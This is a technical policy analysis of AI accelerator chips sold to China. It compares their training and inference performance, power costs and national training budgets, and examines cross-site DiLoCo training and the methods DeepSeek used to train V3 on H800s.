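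In training, the developer already has the text, so a chip can process thousands of tokens together. Multiplying an 8,192 × 8,192 table of weights by the inputs for 8,192 tokens takes 1.1 trillion operations. The weights, inputs and outputs are 134 MB each, or about 403 MB in all, so the multiplication takes roughly 2,700 operations per byte, far above every chip's ridge point.

When generating text, by contrast, a model produces one token at a time, because each new token depends on those before it. A chip that serves 16 conversations together therefore processes only 16 tokens at each step. It still has to read all 134 MB of weights, but it performs only 2.1 billion operations, or 16 per byte, which is below even the H20's ridge point.

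| Chip | Training: arithmetic | Training: memory | Generating: arithmetic | Generating: memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 3.5 ms | 0.20 ms | 7 µs | 66 µs |
| H20 | 7.4 ms | 0.10 ms | 15 µs | 34 µs |
| H100 | 1.1 ms | 0.12 ms | 2 µs | 40 µs |
| B200 | 0.5 ms | 0.05 ms | 1 µs | 17 µs |

These times assume that each chip reaches its peak rates. Each job takes as long as its slower part, so the H20 takes 6.7 times as long as the H100 on the training job but finishes the generating job about 16% sooner.

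Experiments support the distinction. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) varied the clock speed of an H200. A slower clock lengthened the processing of prompts, which a model reads many tokens at a time, as in training. It made little difference to the main multiplications in text generation, because memory was already limiting their speed. *How Much Parallelism Is "Free"?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured ordinary model layers on an H20 and found that extra tokens added almost no time until the chip got close to its ridge point. The rule worked less well for other parts of a model, where software pads small batches with useless arithmetic.

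### Links between chips

A large training run also needs many chips, which must keep exchanging results. One common method splits every layer of the model among the eight chips in a server. Each chip computes its share, and all eight then combine their partial results. The next table gives the time for one pass through a typical layer, again with 8,192 tokens and at peak rates. Advertised link speeds count both directions, so a chip can send data at only half the advertised speed.

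| Chip | Arithmetic | Exchange of results |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5.3 ms | 1.6 ms |
| A800 | 5.3 ms | 2.3 ms |
| H800 | 1.7 ms | 2.3 ms |
| H100 | 1.7 ms | 1.0 ms |
| H20 | 11.1 ms | 1.0 ms |

The A800 and H800 have the same link speed, but the limit is a much bigger problem for the H800. Its arithmetic is so fast that exchanging data between chips takes longer than the arithmetic itself. On an A800, the exchange takes less than half as long as the arithmetic, and good software can do much of it in the background. Developers can also divide the model in ways that need less traffic, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with its H800s. The slower links make training on an H800 harder and less efficient, but not impossible.

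The H20 has the opposite problem. Its links run at full speed, but a developer needs nearly seven H20s to match the peak arithmetic speed of one H100. It can still train models.

### Why an H20 can generate text faster than an H100

The H100e measure compares 8-bit arithmetic, so an H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100 (296/1,979). By memory bandwidth, it would count as 1.19 (4.0/3.35). The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argued in 2025 that the H20 was 20% faster than the H100 at inference and that the government should stop its export. The 20% figure came from an analysis SemiAnalysis published in November 2023, before the H20 went into mass production. The figure almost exactly matches the bandwidth ratio, so it is best read as an estimate of the H20's relative speed when memory bandwidth is the only limit.

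For an ordinary model in which every token uses all the weights, the H20 keeps that advantage only up to about 44 simultaneous conversations. Beyond that, its arithmetic capacity becomes the bottleneck, while the H100 still has plenty to spare. The operator of a busy commercial service would want larger batches than that.

Two features of current models widen the range. First, many use a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the model. A batch of tokens may then need most of the weights, with few tokens sharing each one. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) calculates the effect for a model with 671 billion parameters, of which each token uses 37 billion. Looking only at the weights, the H20's arithmetic would become the bottleneck at about 670 simultaneous requests, compared with 37 if each token used every weight. Including the model's other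 work with long texts lowers the 670 to about 225. Second, models read a record of the earlier text for every new token. Each conversation has its own record, so bigger batches do not reduce the amount of reading per conversation. Liu's figures are calculations, calibrated partly on a real cluster of 16 H20s, and the planned tests of complete workloads had not yet been done.

Other designs suit the H100 better. *GQLA* (2026) examines the H20-3e, a later version of the H20 with even more bandwidth, and finds that attention software tuned for the H800 performs too many operations per byte for this chip. Arithmetic then becomes the bottleneck, and some of the bandwidth goes unused. An H20 owner may need different software to get the advertised benefit.

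The H20's slow prompt processing is a bigger drawback. For an 8,192-token prompt on the same 671-billion-parameter model, Liu calculates that 16 H20s need at least 256 milliseconds before the first word of the answer, compared with about 38 for 16 H100s. If a service kept an H100 busy with prompts 10% of the time and with generation the other 90%, an H20 would take about 1.4 times as long to do the same work (0.1 × 6.7 + 0.9 × 0.84). The H20 is faster only if prompts take up less than about 3% of the H100's time. So "20% faster at inference" is true of generation under good conditions, but probably not of most complete services. An operator with both kinds of chip can avoid much of this loss by processing prompts on H800s and generating answers on H20s.

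Bandwidth also overstates a chip's speed when the chip serves a single user. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026), Josef Chen ran models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for one user at a time. A cheap L4 card reached about 81% of its peak bandwidth, but an H100 reached only 27%. Liu attributes such shortfalls to the fixed overhead of starting each small operation, which takes a larger share of the total time on a faster chip. For a small model with one user, an older chip may therefore be closer in speed to an H100 than its arithmetic or bandwidth suggests.

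### What the H100e measure leaves out

The 1.9 million chips that Nvidia legally sold in China equal 441,000 H100s in arithmetic speed but about 2.1 million in memory bandwidth, and H20s supply 85% of that bandwidth. The higher figure is an upper bound, because it assumes the fastest version of every chip and a workload that only generates text. The lower figure is the better guide for large training runs. For a service that runs existing models, the right figure is somewhere between the two.

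H100e can also overstate how useful an A100 is for training. The A100's official value of 0.32 is based on its 624 trillion INT8 operations per second, which are of little use in training. An A100 training in BF16 is worth only 0.16 of an H100 training in FP8, about half the official value. H100e also leaves out memory bandwidth, so an H200 counts as exactly one H100e despite having 43% more bandwidth than an H100.

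The American export rules that shaped the H20 also ignored memory bandwidth. They scored a chip by multiplying its arithmetic rate by the bit length of each operation, which gave the H20 2,368 points, less than half the A100's 4,992. IFP recommended adding memory bandwidth, which affects how fast a chip can generate text. It noted that developers now use text generation to make training data and in reinforcement learning, where a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. The H20 can therefore help build a new model even though it is a poor chip for the main training run.

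### The cost of electricity

Comparing only the chips' power draw makes old hardware look better than it is, because a server's processors, fans and network equipment also use power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the power draw of common servers per accelerator. The H20 figure below comes from *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Adamson, Khan and colleagues, 2025), which cites a Chinese source. The GB200 is a server version of the Blackwell design.

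| Chip | Server watts per chip | Watts per H100e | Watts per TB/s of bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 813 | 2,580 | 400 |
| H100 | 1,275 | 1,275 | 380 |
| H20 | 525 | 3,500 | 130 |
| GB200 | 1,833 | 725 | 230 |

For the same arithmetic, an A100 needs about 3.6 times as much electricity as a GB200, and an H20 needs nearly five times as much. For memory-limited work, the H20 looks like the most efficient chip in the table, but its server power figure is suspiciously low. If the rest of an H20 server drew as much power as the rest of an H100 server, the H20 would need about 250 watts per TB/s, still well below the H100 and close to the GB200.

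The total cost of serving a model falls even faster with new chips. Nvidia cites a SemiAnalysis benchmark from April 2026 in which a million tokens from the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B cost about $0.09 on an H100 and $0.02 on a B200. The two tests used different software and slightly different speeds, so the chip accounts for only part of the difference. But a company selling tokens on H100s would struggle to match the prices of a competitor using B200s, and one using A100s would probably struggle more.

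One megawatt of server power supports about 390 H100e of A100s or 1,380 H100e of GB200s, which matters to an owner who is short of power. An owner with spare power can still run A100s for much less than it would cost to replace them. Adamson and colleagues estimate from Epoch's data on large training clusters that energy makes up about 10% of a cluster's lifetime cost. If a given amount of work costs $100 on a new cluster, about $10 of that is energy. The same work on A100s might use $36 of energy, but their owner has already paid for the chips.

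Chinese state-backed developers have even less reason to stop using older chips. Adamson and colleagues note that China generates several times as much electricity as the United States, and they argue that subsidies could easily cover a 20% cost penalty on a training cluster. Anyone who wants a particular result rather than a profit on each token also has less reason to stop. Running 1,000 A100s for three months takes about 1.8 million kilowatt-hours before cooling, or $142,000 at 8 cents each. GB200s with the same peak arithmetic performance would use about $40,000 of electricity. Saving $100,000 is unlikely to decide whether a government laboratory goes ahead with a project. A server with eight A100s costs about 52 cents an hour to power.

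## From a number of chips to a training budget

The training compute that a set of chips can deliver is the product of four numbers:

*C* = *N* × *P* × *U* × *T*

Here *N* is the number of chips and *P* is each chip's peak rate in FLOP per second. *U* is utilisation, the share of that peak rate that a real workload achieves, and *T* is the length of the run in seconds. The result, *C*, is the training budget in FLOP.

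DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Suppose a developer runs the same number of chips in BF16 for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40% utilisation. An H800 peaks at 989 trillion FLOP per second, so the budget is

2,048 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 7.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The table below repeats the calculation for all the chips Nvidia legally sold to China, using ChinaTalk's counts. It also divides each result by the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, which Epoch AI estimates at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

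| Chips | Number | Peak BF16 rate (trillion FLOP/s) | Budget for 100 days (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster of H800s | 2,048 | 989 | 7.0 × 10²⁴ | 0.3 |
| All A100s | 197,789 | 312 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 10 |
| All A800s | 121,077 | 312 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 6 |
| All H800s | 116,423 | 989 | 4.0 × 10²⁶ | 19 |
| All H20s | 1,495,352 | 148 | 7.6 × 10²⁶ | 36 |
| All four models | 1,930,641 | | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 72 |

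### How solid the inputs are

The peak rates are the most certain inputs and the chip counts the least. If only 75% to 90% of the legal stock still works, the total falls from 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP to between 1.1 × 10²⁷ and 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Meta reported 38% to 43% utilisation when it trained its largest Llama 3 model, so 40% is realistic for a skilled team on one well-built cluster. Epoch AI assumes 30% when it estimates the output of a newer American site that trains in 8-bit formats. An owner who reached only 30% in BF16 would have three quarters of the training budget shown in the table. An H800 owner could exceed the table's figures by training in FP8.

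The 100-day run length reflects actual practice. OpenAI needed 90 to 100 days to train GPT-4, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). A 300-day run is physically possible and would triple every budget in the table. Developers avoid such long runs partly because better chips and methods appear in the meantime, so a competitor who starts later can finish first. An owner who can't buy better chips has less reason to hurry, although waiting for better methods may still be worthwhile.

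### The largest training runs of late 2026

Developers usually keep their training compute secret. The best recent figure is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In October 2026, the New York Times put its training at nearly an octillion (10²⁷) calculations, presumably based on an outside estimate. *AI: AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) repeats the number and adds that it is fifty million times the 18 quintillion calculations used to train GPT-1, which works out to 9 × 10²⁶.

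The record for 2025 was about half as large. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4 took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A doubling in about a year is slow for this field. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate the record would have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ within a year of Grok 4. Either growth has slowed or somebody has trained a larger model without publishing the figure. A larger run is possible, because the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, enough for 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days on the same assumptions as the table. About 10²⁷ is a reasonable figure for the largest runs of late 2026, but it could be several times too low.

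Many leading models need far less. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that these include some models that advanced the frontier, and that some took much less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that McCandlish later clarified that the totals include post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow the main run. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

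A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy 293,000 H800s for 100 days, two and a half times as many as China bought. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time would need 29,000 H800s, a quarter of the number China bought, or 93,000 A100s, a little under half of China's A100s.

A developer with 10²⁶ FLOP may not be able to build what Anthropic built with that much compute, because the result also depends on data and training methods. Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its peers, and a less efficient developer would need more compute to build the same model.

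### Why one developer cannot spend the national total

The four chip models together give a training budget of 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than GPT-6 Astra's training used. But no single developer owns all those chips, and one that did would probably not use them all for one run.

Outsiders know more about the American industry than about China's, and it gives some idea of how a country's chips are divided among their owners. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together used less than half. Large owners also need chips for their other businesses. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but Epoch's best guess is that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, used slightly under half of that share, because Google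 rents chips to customers and needs more for its own products. Meta also uses its chips to select what appears in Instagram feeds. China's big internet companies have similar businesses, so the chips they bought are not all available to their AI teams either.

A laboratory also has to divide the compute it gets among several uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly in 2025 between R&D and serving users. In 2024, most of OpenAI's R&D compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. If both patterns held, a final run would get less than a quarter of the total.

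The numbers for OpenAI allow a rough check. Epoch's median estimate is that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. Running for 100 days at 40% utilisation, those chips would deliver about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, or about a sixth of that. The true share was probably lower, because OpenAI kept adding chips in 2026.

If one Chinese company owned 15% of the legal Nvidia stock, the top of the range for OpenAI's share of the world total, its full budget for 100 days would be 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If it also gave a sixth of its capacity to one run, that run would get 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which happens to equal Epoch's figure for the largest Llama 3.1 model from 2024. The lower figure is cautious, because a company could serve its users from Huawei chips or rented foreign ones and keep its Nvidia chips for training, and a government could order it to. The largest run by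 a single large owner would probably fall between the two figures, closer to the lower one in ordinary commercial conditions.

The chips also have to work as one machine, and a very large cluster could break down often. At the rate of interruption that Meta reported for Llama 3, a cluster of all 116,000 H800s would be interrupted about every 26 minutes. Good software can cope with that. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, simulated a much worse case, in which 150,000 chips each fail once a year and the cluster loses one every three and a half minutes. Ordinary training software did useful work 72% of the time, compared with 88% for software that could drop the broken part and carry on.

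A cluster of all the H800s would need about 150 megawatts before cooling, if an H800 server draws as much power as an H100 server. The largest American sites are approaching a gigawatt, so electricity would not rule out such a cluster. The harder problem is that the chips already sit in many data centres with different owners. One site may have a few thousand, and a developer who wants more must bring in chips from other sites or find a way to train across several sites.

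### How DiLoCo trains across sites

In ordinary training, each group of chips works on its own batch of text, and all the groups combine their corrections before the next step. This happens many thousands of times in a run. The links inside a data centre are fast enough for this. Epoch AI calculates that training a model of 671 billion parameters this way over a typical home internet connection would take about 5,000 years.

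DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", avoids most of this traffic. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced it in 2023. Each site holds a complete copy of the model, and training proceeds in rounds:

1. Every site starts from the same weights, θ, and takes its own portion of the training text.
2. Each site trains alone for *H* ordinary steps, without contacting the others. These are the inner steps, and *H* might be anything from 30 to 500.
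3. Site *m* now has its own weights, θₘ. It subtracts them from the starting weights to get the change Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
4. The sites exchange these changes and average them: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) / *M*, where *M* is the number of sites.
5. A second procedure, the outer optimiser, uses Δ to update the original θ. All sites copy the result and begin the next round.

Suppose one weight starts at 1.00 at two sites. After the inner steps, it is 0.90 at the first site and 0.94 at the second. The decreases are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. Subtracting that from 1.00 gives 0.92, the average of the two sites' weights. DiLoCo improves on this averaging by adding momentum. If earlier rounds also pushed the weight down, the outer optimiser moves it somewhat below 0.92, and if they pushed it up, the optimiser lowers it by less.

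If the sites exchange changes every 100 steps instead of every step, total traffic falls by a factor of 100. But between exchanges, each site improves its own copy of the model on its own text, so the copies drift apart. Their average is usually a bit worse than one model that all the sites had trained together. A larger *H* reduces traffic but lets the copies drift further apart.

Basic DiLoCo still sends everything in one burst, so the chips sit idle during the transfer. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the weights into fragments and exchanges one fragment at a time while training continues. The sites can also round each change to 8 or 4 bits instead of 32, which cuts the traffic by another factor of four or eight.

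### The public runs so far

Each of these runs took roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Passing a token through the model takes 2 FLOP per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out the corrections to the parameters takes about 4 more. Covenant-72B has 72 billion parameters and its developers trained it on 1.1 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × 72 × 10⁹ × 1.1 × 10¹² = 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

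| Run | Year | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Reported cost of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 18% of time spent on exchanges |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | No direct comparison |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5.5% of time spent on exchanges |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, longest test | 2026 | 5 billion | 1 trillion | 3 × 10²² | 0.3 points on text tests |

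*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these, a run over the ordinary internet that anyone with suitable hardware could join. Up to 20 participants contributed in each round, and each needed at least eight B200s. Each participant trained alone for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then spent 70 seconds exchanging model changes with the others.

To keep the exchange short, each participant sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 parameter changes, using 2 bits for the size of each and 12 for its position. This averaged 0.22 bits per parameter instead of 32, which shrank an update from 288 GB to about 2 GB. Each participant kept whatever it had not sent and added it to the next round's changes.

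Lidin and colleagues report a compute utilisation of 94.5%, meaning the share of time that participants' chips were computing. This differs from *U* in the budget formula. Each participant processed about 12 million tokens per 20-minute window. On eight B200s, that is roughly 24% of the peak BF16 rate, and the percentage is lower for participants with more chips. Using 94.5% for *U* would therefore overstate the budget about fourfold.

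On common tests the model roughly matches Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. It answered 67.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2, but scored nearly four points lower on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The internet run used less compute than Llama 2, which took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, but Lidin and colleagues warn that the comparison is not controlled because the two models learned from different text. Better data could easily hide an efficiency loss from the training method.

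The earlier runs look weaker. Consilience scored 24.2% on MMLU, no better than guessing among four answers, although it used nearly five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1. Epoch AI places INTELLECT-1 about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a much smaller model trained conventionally with a similar amount of compute. These results are weak evidence of what a skilled laboratory could achieve.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues ran the cleaner test, because they trained the same model both ways. Sites do not have to stay synchronized in their version of DiLoCo. Each group of chips, or learner, trains continuously and sends fragments of its weights to a central program. After a short wait, that program combines the fragments that have arrived, giving more influence to learners that have processed more text. If one learner breaks down, the others continue.

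With eight learners and a model of 5 billion parameters, the average score on text tests was 69.8, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training. Scores on image tests were nearly equal. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year, the decoupled system did useful work 88% of the time and the ordinary one 58%. The team also mixed two generations of Google's own AI chips, some of them 18% slower than others, and the resulting model was as good as one from a system that waited for the slowest chips. The speed gap between an A100 and an H800 is far wider, but an owner could give the A100 sites about three times as many chips to keep all the sites at a similar pace.

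### How far the method scales

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates a larger loss. It draws on earlier experiments in which going from one site to eight was equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase is equivalent to another cut by a factor of 1.5, the total cut is a factor of 2.25 at 64 sites and a factor of six at 10,000.

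The newer results suggest that 1.5 is too high for eight sites. Douillard, Rush and colleagues also trained a model of 2 billion parameters with about a twentieth of the compute, and it averaged 60.1 on text tests, about ten points lower. At that rate, a factor of 1.5 in compute would lower the score by about 1.4 points, but the observed drop was only 0.3. This inference is crude because it relies on noisy tests of small models, but it fits the team's finding that DiLoCo compares better with ordinary training as models grow.

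Even under Epoch's penalty, dividing all the H800s in China among eight sites would leave about two-thirds of their effective training budget, or 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 4.0 × 10²⁶. Each site would hold about 14,500 chips, fewer than the 16,384 on which Meta trained Llama 3. Dividing the chips among 64 sites would reduce the budget to 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The sites would probably have enough bandwidth. At 4 bits per parameter, the changes to a trillion-parameter model come to 500 GB, which a 100-gigabit-per-second line carries in 40 seconds. If the sites exchanged changes every hundred steps, they could send them while training continued. Epoch AI thinks that known techniques would allow much larger runs than INTELLECT-1 even over ordinary internet connections. It estimates that smaller updates could allow 64 times as much training compute, and that overlapping the exchange with training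 could multiply that by four, for a total of about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For companies with dedicated lines, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart.

This also weakens ChinaTalk's assumption that the million or so H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad are unsuitable for large-scale training because signals take too long to travel. Distance matters little when sites exchange results only every half hour, and not at all if the whole run stays inside one foreign data centre.

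Epoch nevertheless doubts that training over the internet will catch up with the frontier this decade. Such training runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, but in December 2025 they were still about a thousand times smaller. The gap remains, since GPT-6 Astra took roughly 2,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. Epoch doubts that it will close mainly because volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather enough chips. It estimates that their networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. The low estimate is based on Folding@home, a volunteer project for simulating proteins, and the high estimate on the machines that run Bitcoin.

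That reasoning doesn't apply to a large company or a government that already has the chips. It would have to get several owners to commit their hardware to one project for months, and it would risk using a method that nobody has publicly tried at this size. A run on all of China's H800s would use over 800 times as much compute as Covenant-72B.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites than the main training run. The chips that generate the model's attempts at a task can use weights that are a few steps out of date, so they don't need to exchange data constantly with the chips that update the weights. For INTELLECT-2, a 2025 project that improved an existing 32-billion-parameter model, Prime Intellect gathered attempts from more than 800 machines. Generating the attempts took four times as much compute as training on them. An owner could generate attempts on H20s at one site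 and send the text to H800s at another for training.

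## Models trained on export-compliant and older chips

Developers have already trained well-known models on A100s and H800s, and some have published enough figures to check the training budgets above. The best A100 examples are American. Meta reported using 1.72 million A100-hours to train the 70-billion-parameter version of its 2023 model Llama 2. The run took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, so each chip did roughly 136 trillion useful operations a second, or 43% of its peak. OpenAI has not disclosed what hardware it used for GPT-4, but SemiAnalysis estimated in 2023 that it used about 25,000 A100s. Chinese companies legally bought nearly eight times that many A100s, in addition to the A800s.

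### DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s

The best-documented training run on an export-compliant chip produced DeepSeek-V3, which the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a cluster of 2,048 H800s, with eight in each server. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Pre-training, the main run on text, covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or 54 days on this cluster. DeepSeek then used 119,000 GPU-hours to teach the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training.

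At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, the training compute was

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

about a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Dividing by 2.664 million hours gives 343 trillion operations a second per chip, which is 35% of the H800's BF16 peak. (The formula leaves out some of the arithmetic for attention, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones, so the true rate was a bit higher.)

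DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in FP8 and used only 17% of the H800's FP8 peak, which is twice its BF16 peak. That speed equals about 34% of the BF16 peak. Meta got 38% to 43% of the BF16 peak without FP8 from its H100s, which have the same arithmetic circuits as the H800. DeepSeek's run was cheap mainly because the model needed little arithmetic for its size, not because the chips worked unusually fast.

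In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 scored 88.5 on MMLU and was broadly comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models of 2024, though it scored lower on factual knowledge in English. The 2,048 chips were less than 2% of the H800s that Nvidia sold to China. All of those H800s could in principle supply the GPU-hours for V3's pre-training in 23 hours.

### How DeepSeek saved arithmetic and memory

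The largest saving came from the mixture-of-experts design. Most of V3's layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and one shared network that every token uses. When a token reaches such a layer, the model:

1. computes a score for how well each expert suits the token;
2. picks the eight experts with the highest scores;
3. sends the token through those eight and the shared network;
4. adds up the results, giving experts with higher scores more weight.

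Each token thus uses about 5.5% of the parameters. A model that used all 671 billion for every token would have taken 18 times as much compute to train. It would probably also have been better, so the compute saving for a given quality is smaller than 18-fold, but still large.

The experts sit on different chips, so an expert that receives too many tokens can hold up the whole cluster. Developers usually discourage this by adding a penalty for uneven use to the training error, but the penalty can make the model worse. DeepSeek relied mainly on an adjustable bias added to each expert's score. For example, a token might score 0.62 for expert A and 0.60 for expert B, with only one place left. If A has been receiving too many tokens, the software gradually lowers its bias, perhaps to −0.03. A's adjusted score is then 0.59, so the token goes to B. The bias affects only the choice of expert, and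 B's output is still weighted according to its original score of 0.60.

DeepSeek also shrank the record of earlier text that a model uses for each new token. An ordinary model stores long lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token, while V3 stores one short list from which it can reconstruct them. Chen, Choudhari and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* that this cuts the memory per token by a factor of about 43. The method, called multi-head latent attention, requires more arithmetic, up to 3.4 times as much per token in one way of running the model. It did little to make pre-training cheaper and helps most when a model generates text, including during reinforcement learning.

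Training in FP8 is difficult because eight bits cover only a narrow range of sizes. The format DeepSeek used can represent values up to 448 and rounds anything much below 0.002 to zero. Software therefore rescales a table of numbers before converting it, so that the largest one fits. If the largest number is 4,480, the software divides everything by ten, and a typical value of 0.005 becomes 0.0005, which rounds to zero. DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scale, so that one very large number affects only its own group. It used groups of 128 for the data passing through the model and blocks of 128 × 128 for the weights.

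The H800 is also imprecise when it adds up FP8 products, because it keeps only about 14 bits of the running total. In a test that summed 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek's software therefore moved the running total to more precise circuits after every 128 products. It also kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including attention and the scoring of experts, in 16 or 32 bits. To test the method, DeepSeek trained two smaller models on about a trillion tokens each, and the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error in a BF16 run.

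Owners of H800s or H20s can copy all of this, while owners of A100s can copy the model's design but not the FP8 training. A100s running at 40% of their BF16 peak would need about 2.7 times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek's H800s did.

### How DeepSeek coped with slower links

The mixture of experts reduces arithmetic but requires more communication between chips. V3's experts were spread over 64 chips in eight servers, so in every layer the cluster had to send each token's data to its chosen experts and collect the results. DeepSeek found that this communication took about as long as the arithmetic, so the chips would have spent about half their time waiting if they had done one after the other.

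DeepSeek first reduced the traffic between chips. It saved enough memory that it didn't have to split every layer among the eight chips in a server, a method that the H800's slower links slow down most. Instead, it divided the layers into 16 consecutive groups, spread them across different sets of chips, and passed each batch of text from one set to the next.

The remaining traffic ran at the same time as the arithmetic. Training passes each batch forward through the model to make predictions, then backward to work out the corrections. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, paired the forward pass of one batch with the backward pass of another. While one batch's data travelled to or from the experts, the chip did arithmetic for the other. If each pass needs one second of arithmetic and one of traffic, two passes in sequence take four seconds, but two overlapping passes can take little more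 than two. DualPipe also fed batches in from both ends of the assembly line, which left fewer chips idle at the start and finish.

DeepSeek set aside 20 of each H800's 132 processing units (15%) to manage traffic between chips. Each chip also had to hold two copies of its part of the model. These overheads may explain some of the low utilisation.

DeepSeek also sent each token to at most four servers. Inside a server, data moved between chips at 160 GB a second, but the links between servers carried only 50 GB a second for each chip. Without the limit, a token whose eight experts were on eight different servers would have to be sent over the slower links eight times. The software chose the servers by adding up the scores of the best experts on each. Once a token reached a server, the internal links passed it to the right chips. Because these links were 3.2 times as fast, the token could use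 about three experts on each server without adding any delay.

The export rules explain only part of this effort. The H800 had slower links inside the server than the H100, but the links between servers were the same. Any developer with a large mixture-of-experts model has to deal with traffic between servers.

Chips with slower arithmetic also need less bandwidth between them. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on its next main model, DeepSeek calculates that each GB per second of bandwidth is enough to keep communication from slowing 6.1 trillion operations per second. At peak FP8 speed, an H800 would need about 322 GB per second for that model. An H20 would need 48, slightly less than V3's cluster had between servers, so a large cluster of H20s is easier to use fully than one of H800s.

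### What the $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million GPU-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour and got $5.576 million. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says that this figure covers only the official training run, though many people took it to be the cost of developing V3. It excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. Because it is a rental price for computing time, it also excludes salaries and the cost of buying a cluster. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from the outputs of a DeepSeek-R1 model, so part of the work behind it was done outside that run.

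ChinaTalk goes further and multiplies the GPU-hours by 1.5, because Chinese laboratories have reason to understate their compute, both to look efficient and to draw less attention to their chips. DeepSeek may have done so, but its published hours for the final run are probably about right. They are consistent with the published size of the model and of its training text. If the true number were 1.5 times as high, BF16 utilisation would fall from 35% to 23%, which would be poor for such a capable team. The total for the whole project is unknown and could easily be several times higher.

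### Other runs on H800s and weaker chips

| Model | Work | Chips | Time | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | Reinforcement learning on V3 | 512 H800s | About 12 days | Close to OpenAI's o1 in maths and coding |
| MiniMax-M1 (June 2025) | Reinforcement learning | 512 H800s | 3 weeks | Competitive with other open-weight reasoning models |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | Full training | H800s, number not public | Not public | Led open-weight models that answer without long reasoning |
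| Ling-Plus (March 2025) | Full training | Several unnamed types, some low-grade | Not public | Similar to other models of its size |
| Hunyuan-Large (November 2024) | Full training | Possibly H20s | Not public | Competitive with larger open-weight models |

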